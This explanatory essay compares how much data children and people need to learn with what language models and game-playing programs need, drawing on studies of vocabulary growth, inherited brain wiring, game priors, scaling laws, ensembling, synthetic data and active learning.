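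For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversations with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. A model doesn't start saying a word at a particular moment, so Frank measured how steeply each word's surprisal (which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability) fell during training. On this measure, κ was about 1. It was also about 1 across 180 separate models trained on between half a million and 24 million words, so repeated training on the same text doesn't explain the result.

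The models' overall progress was just as steady. Each doubling of the training text removed about a fifth of the error that more data could still remove. For children, the equivalent share grew with age.

This is good evidence that children's vocabularies grow differently from these models' knowledge of words, but the size of the difference is less certain. Parents report what a child says, so a toddler who becomes more talkative may seem to have just learned words that the toddler already understood. Frank also notes that the conclusion comes from how well a formula fits the data, not from an experiment that changed what children heard.

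The two values of κ are also hard to compare because a parent's checklist is all or nothing, while a model's surprisal falls gradually. If a child starts to say "spoon" once the evidence for the word passes a certain level, the change from silence to speech will be abrupt even if the evidence builds up at a constant rate. The formula will then give a high κ. Frank fitted the same type of curve to both children and models and still found a large gap, but the curves measure different things.

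The number of times children hear a word before saying it is more direct evidence. Frank estimates that this number falls sharply with age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Some rare words may be easy to learn for other reasons, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

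The models in this study were also small, with 124 million parameters, and had only ordinary pretraining. Larger models can learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, so they may show something like acceleration after enough training. Nobody has yet shown such acceleration in a model limited to a child's amount of data.

### What the recordings leave out

In all these experiments, the model gets less information than a child does, even when the number of words is the same. BabyView contains about 51 hours of English-language video per child, a little over 1% of one year's waking time. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice and gestures, so a model can learn almost nothing from "look at that!"

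A camera doesn't record touch, taste, temperature or the sense of the body's position. It can show a hand lifting a box but not how heavy the box feels. A model might learn to guess the weight from how slowly the hand moves, whereas the child feels it directly.

A model also can't choose what happens next. A child who wonders whether a lid comes off can pull it, and one who doesn't understand a word can ask. The video reflects some of the child's choices, because the camera turns with the child's head. But it records only what that child happened to try, which may not be what would most improve the model.

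In 2025, BabyLM tested a limited form of practice in a track where models wrote text and learned from a larger model's response. The winning model completed stories, which a Llama model graded for coherence, readability and creativity. The winner scored 54.4 on the language tasks, well below GPT-BERT's 62.7. But it practiced only by writing, so the result is weak evidence about what a model could learn by handling objects or asking its own questions.

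## Why people need less data

An average twelve-year-old has heard about 81 million words, and Llama 3.1's training text contains about 140,000 times as many. Researchers have suggested that people need less data because they inherit a partly organised brain, bring years of experience to each new task, have larger networks, do more computation on each example, and choose what to learn.

These explanations don't have to account for the whole 140,000-fold difference in words, because the child and the model don't learn the same things. Llama 3.1 can answer questions about law, chemistry and computer code that hardly any twelve-year-old could. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, adds that even language models from 2022 were better than people at predicting the next word. The ratio of words therefore doesn't measure sample efficiency. But there is still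 a real gap to explain, because models trained on as many words as a child know much less about the world than the child does.

### What people inherit

A copy of a language model starts with a complete set of weights, but the human genome is too small to hold the equivalent for a brain. DNA has four letters, so each letter carries 2 bits, and the genome's 3 billion letters hold at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is a full byte for each letter.) Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, about 170,000 times what the genome can hold.

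The genome can still contain rules for building a brain. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its nearest neighbours" takes up very little space and works for a network of any size. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rather than clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. In people, inheritance and learning work together. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, but have to learn whose faces they are.

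Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much of a neural network a few simple rules can specify. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and a second network with only about 2,000 to reproduce the first one's weights. The small network received labels for two neurons and predicted the strength of the connection between them. They then rebuilt the large network from these predictions, trained it a little more, and repeated the process, which pushed it towards weights that simple rules could describe. The final version, built only from the small network's predictions, recognised 94% of new digits before any further training. A network with random weights recognised 10%, and a fully trained one recognised 98%.

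These inherited rules gave a network a head start but didn't make it learn faster. In a similar test on colour photographs, the rebuilt network started at 76% and then improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had reached 76% by training. Rules from the digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. Transfer worked better when the researchers used rules from photographs to build only the first layers of a network that then learned to read house numbers.

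Inherited wiring can therefore replace nearly all learning when a task stays the same for many generations, but it can't contain English vocabulary or the rules of the road. It is also unclear how far wiring can be compressed. The digit network's starting accuracy fell to 79% when the rules for setting its weights were about 1,000 times smaller than the weights themselves, and the human cortex would need 170,000-fold compression.

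People may also inherit good ways of learning. Patel suggests that evolution supplied something like a training program's settings and loss functions, which define what a learner tries to improve, and that the brain then learns within a lifetime. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Patel that the loss functions were more important than the settings. In people, they would include curiosity, pain, and enjoyment of company.

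The best evidence that drives help learning comes from curiosity. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from points gets almost no feedback. Agent57, a DeepMind program that also rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on this game and the 56 others in the Atari collection. The right drive can evidently determine whether a program learns a task at all, but this doesn't show that it lets the program learn from as little play as a person. According to the LessWrong post, Byrnes doubts that drives explain much of the gap.

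Developers have tried to imitate inheritance by training models on artificial patterns before training them on text. In an experiment described in the post, a model first learned to predict grids of symbols that changed according to hidden rules. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on later text by up to 6%. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced most of this improvement, but the gain disappeared when the layer that reads tokens started with smaller random numbers.

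With the best settings for each method, an extra stage of training on artificial patterns still helped models that then trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child hears. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Stern and colleagues found that when total compute was fixed, adding the artificial stage never led to better text prediction than training only on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models also lost what they had learned from the patterns once they began training on text.

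### What people already know

Many comparisons are between an experienced person and a network that starts with random weights. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded human games and then, by the LessWrong post's estimate, played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. But the person already knows what buildings, armies and maps are before playing their first game.

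Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They designed a game in which the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies, and gave players no instructions. They then changed how the game looked or how its ladders worked, but kept the layout the same. They recruited a separate group of 120 people for each version.

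| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures in empty space look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as enemies that look like coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures in empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
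| Plain blocks replace objects, with decoy blocks all around | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

General knowledge mattered more than specific facts. Players who couldn't recognise a key or a door took a little over twice as long as usual. Players who also couldn't tell which blocks were objects took four times as long. When all the cues were hidden, players took 11 times as long, and the true effect may be larger because many people gave up before finishing.

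Dubey and colleagues also tested a program driven by curiosity on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions with familiar graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million with either. The unfamiliar graphics hardly affected the program because it started with no knowledge of ladders or monsters.

Visual knowledge can't explain the whole difference. People who spent 20 minutes on the hardest version of the main game made about 60,000 actions, at about 3,000 a minute. That is roughly 1/65 of what the program needed on an easier game. Some of the remaining gap could come from knowledge the experiment didn't remove, such as knowing that things fall and that arrow keys move a character. The program was also an early one, and newer programs learn from much less play.

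Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021) took the reverse approach and built concepts such as objects, physics and goals into a program, which learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagree about what this shows. One argues that human efficiency must come largely from prior knowledge, since a known learning method can match that efficiency when given similar knowledge. Another objects that the program wasn't a deep neural network, so its success isn't evidence about how such networks could learn.

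### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and argues that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software on. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours, so Waymo's total is about 80 times as long and Tesla's is about 4,000 times as long.

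These ratios are only a rough guide to how much driving a computer needs to learn. The companies don't necessarily train on every mile their cars drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which its ratio doesn't include. The companies also aim for much safer driving than a typical teenager's.

Byrnes agrees that life experience should count, but thinks this doesn't solve the main puzzle. No known general-purpose learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Byrnes argues that if one existed, someone would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

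The post's author replies that such a program might be too big for a car. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while a brain has about 150 trillion synapses. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more than 30 hours.

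Language models also learn quickly after broad training. A frontier model can often pick up a new notation from a single example in its prompt. But Patel points out that developers still collect work from hundreds of experts to teach a trained model a new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Prior experience alone therefore doesn't make a model learn as efficiently as a person, at least when the new skill has to be trained into its weights.

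### The size of the brain

Larger models reach the same loss with less data, and the brain may be larger than any current model. The LessWrong post compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which would make the brain 15 times larger if one synapse counts as one parameter.

A formula from the 2022 paper on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model gives an estimate of how much data size can save:

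loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to their training runs and got a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Training compute is proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when adding 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as adding 1% more data:

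a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

At that point, the extra loss from limited size is b/a times the extra loss from limited data, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. An infinitely large model has no extra loss from limited size. It can therefore reach the same total loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published constants, an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) corrected the fit to roughly a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, which lowers the factor to about 7. With either set of constants, a model 15 times larger would need about a quarter as much data.

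Patel estimates that larger size can reduce the data needed by a factor of about 10 at most. Since people seem to be thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models, Patel concludes that size can't close the gap and that people must be on a different scaling curve. The LessWrong post gives size more weight, arguing that a short life limits how much data a brain can get, so evolution would have favoured a very large network that learns as much as possible from each observation.

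Patel is right about models trained with the best split of compute between size and data, but developers often train a small model on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the published constants imply that limited size adds about twice as much loss as limited data. An infinitely large model could match it with about 1/55 of the data. Size therefore matters more for small models, such as those that have to fit in a car, than for the largest ones, but a factor of 55 is still far below 140,000.

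The formula might not hold for such extreme cases. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on billions of tokens of mostly unrepeated text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained large models on only 200 million tokens, with as many passes over them as helped. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it memorised the text. The formula can't produce this result because it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model.

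Larger models did better again when the researchers increased weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell quickly with size but appeared to be levelling off at about 4.9 bits per token, compared with 5.4 for the best standard run. Kim and colleagues estimate that standard training would need 2.29 times as much data to match an infinitely large model trained this way. That number isn't directly comparable with 8.5, because their standard models were already large for their data and had trained on it several times.

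The largest model tested had 7 parameters for each token of training text. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has nearly a million synapses for each token an average child has heard by age twelve. No experiment comes close to that ratio, so a network of the brain's size could behave differently. But the measured loss was already levelling off, so there is little reason to expect that size alone would enormously reduce the data needed.

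### More computation on each example

Learners can also get more out of the same data by working on it for longer, most simply by rereading it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, but the benefit of further passes shrinks quickly.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helps more, because models with different random starting weights learn somewhat different patterns. Kim and colleagues estimate that averaging an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would match standard training on 5.17 times as much data. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reached a factor of 3.75 without extrapolation. A single small model trained on text generated by eight others kept 83% of their advantage, so most of the improvement can be kept without continuing to run many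 models.

The method also helped a model that had already been trained on a wide range of text. Kim and colleagues took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on 73 billion tokens of the same material.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) went further with just 100 million tokens, close to what an average child hears by age twelve. The training program repeatedly raises and lowers the size of its adjustments to a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and saves a copy at the end of each cycle. Each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predicted probabilities. A final step sets how much weight each copy's predictions get.

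After a total of 960 passes over the text, the combined copies predicted new text as well as an ordinary model would with about 12.9 times as much data. The gains were shrinking fast by then, since 256 passes had already given a factor of about 12. The 960 passes took roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which is a few hundred times less than the central estimate for what a twelve-year-old's brain has done. Nobody seems to have tried using as much computation as a child's brain does to train a model on a childhood's worth of words.

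A model can also learn from rewritten versions of its training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* that using 32 rephrased versions of each document was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much data. Combining the versions into one long document, or inserting explanations into the original, raised this to as much as 1.80 times.

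The LessWrong post describes a related method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. A model learns to write one document from another on a similar subject, then writes new documents to train the final model. On question-answering tests, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement that researchers got from using 20 times as much distinct text. The model that writes the new documents is trained on the same collection of text as the final model, though the method also uses an outside model to find similar documents.

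Multiplying all these factors would exaggerate the total saving because they overlap. For example, the factor of 12.9 already includes the benefits of a large model, many passes and combined predictions. Even if the factor of 8.5 for infinite size were separate, the product would be only about 110.

### Practising in imagination

In games, extra computation has reduced the data needed by much more. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of the game that predicts what each action will lead to, and uses it to try out possible moves before acting. It also reviews old experience as its predictions improve. Its 2021 predecessor, EfficientZero, came close to the results of DQN, an early DeepMind program, with one five-hundredth as much play.

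According to the LessWrong post, EfficientZero V2 had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1, its median was 1.29 and its average was 2.43. A few very high scores raised the average, such as 62,000 points in Asterix, where the human benchmark is 8,500.

It beat the human benchmark in only 15 of the 26 games, and some of its losses were just as lopsided. In Private Eye, it scored 100 points, while the human benchmark was about 70,000. According to the post, programs of this kind tend to fail when points are rare or when the player has to explore systematically. In such games, people can guess what is worth trying because they already know something about the objects on the screen.

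Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It learned to predict video of the game from 2,500 hours of recordings, then practised inside its own predictions. It did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data, although it found a diamond in fewer than 1% of attempts. It also learned most of what actions do when only 100 hours of the recordings included the players' key presses and mouse movements. A learner that has watched a lot might therefore need only a little experience of acting.

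Byrnes argues that the count should include imagined practice. AlphaZero learned from 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. People who replay a memory or imagine a chess game mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings, so imagining takes time they could spend taking in new data. One commenter suggested that people might run much faster simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

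This objection matters when the purpose is to explain human learning. A developer with plenty of computers but little data can still use imagined practice to reduce the data needed. The post notes that language models have nothing quite like this. Their reinforcement learning consists of real attempts at tasks, not practice inside a learned model of the world.

### Choosing what to learn

Learners who choose their own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a child wants to know how far a cup can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls, and the answer is between 0 and 100 millimetres. The child can find it to within a millimetre in seven tries by always testing the middle of the remaining range. Someone who only watches other people put cups down at random distances would need to see about 200 placements. The saving grows with the precision required. However, it is largest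 for simple questions like this one, and children don't control most of what they hear.

People also choose how to organise what they learn. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compared people with three language models on a small task. The learners had to work out a made-up ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by skill at chess. At first they saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Einstein is better at chess than Lincoln", and judged each one true or false. Later they also judged reversed statements and pairs they had never seen together.

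The models learned in two ways. Fine-tuning trained some added weights on the statements. In the other condition, the weights stayed fixed and the earlier statements and answers remained in the prompt.

| Learner | Repetitions needed to exceed 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Models with the statements in the prompt | 2 |
| People | 10 |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 |

The fine-tuned models needed 3.5 times as many repetitions as people and still scored lower on the test afterwards. People averaged 86 to 90% across the whole test, depending on the ranking they had to learn, while the models averaged 73 to 79%. The models answered every statement they had trained on correctly, but did no better than guessing when the names were reversed.

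Some people turned the separate statements into a single ordered list without being told to. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others and answered questions about new pairs faster. One of the models hadn't made such a list by itself, but it answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put one in its prompt.

The comparison favours people somewhat, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the original statements well enough. The number of repetitions also depends on the fine-tuning settings, and the researchers tried only a few. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model that reasons at length might write the list without help. But to learn as these people did, it would also have to keep the list in its weights once the prompt was gone.
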